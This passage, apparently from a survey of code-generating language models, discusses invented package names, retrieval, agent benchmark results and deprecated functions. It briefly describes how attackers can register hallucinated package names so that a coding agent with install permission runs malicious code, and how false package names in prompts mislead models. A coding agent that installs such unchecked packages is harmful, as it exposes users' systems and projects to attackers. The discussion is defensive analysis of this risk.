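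Retrieval again helps only some of the time. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in four programming languages, and retrieved package information lowered the rate of invented package names in 18 of the 32 model-language combinations. Prompts that mentioned made-up packages raised the rate by up to 45 points, so a model may use false information from a user as readily as true information from documentation.

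*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model generates them, much as the type-constrained system blocks type errors. A list of real packages can rule out invented names, but not real packages that are unsuited to the task. An invented name will also pass the check once an attacker has registered it.

### Whether agents need stored knowledge

An AI agent can read the installed version of a library, search its documentation, run the code and correct whatever fails, so gaps in its model's stored knowledge may matter little. The gains from error messages support this view, as do the results of some agents that Misra and colleagues tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of their problems with a web search tool, and 55.3% when it could also run code.

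The other results are less encouraging. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems with a plain prompt, but only 24 to 34% as an agent with web search, and 33 to 50% when it could also run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8% both on its own and inside Claude Code, where it had internet access and could run commands. GPT-4.1 did improve, from 48.5% to 55.5%, in an agent program called Goose. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

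Cipollone and colleagues argue that stored knowledge would still matter to a stronger agent because a model may write hundreds of library calls in a single pass and looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it has stored the old form of a function, it detects no gap and doesn't look up the current form.

Running code exposes an outdated function only if the function fails, and deprecated functions often keep working for years. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the best of the models adapted for the task solved 26.8% of the problems when only solutions using current functions counted, and 4.9 percentage points more when deprecated functions were also allowed. An agent that checked its code only by running it would have accepted those extra solutions, and the project would break when the library removed the functions.

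Malicious packages are even harder to catch by running code, because they install successfully. In TrendAI's tests, coding agents with web search invented about half as many packages as models without it, but they still invented one or two on the most complex tasks. An agent with permission to install packages could run an attacker's code before anyone had checked the package name.
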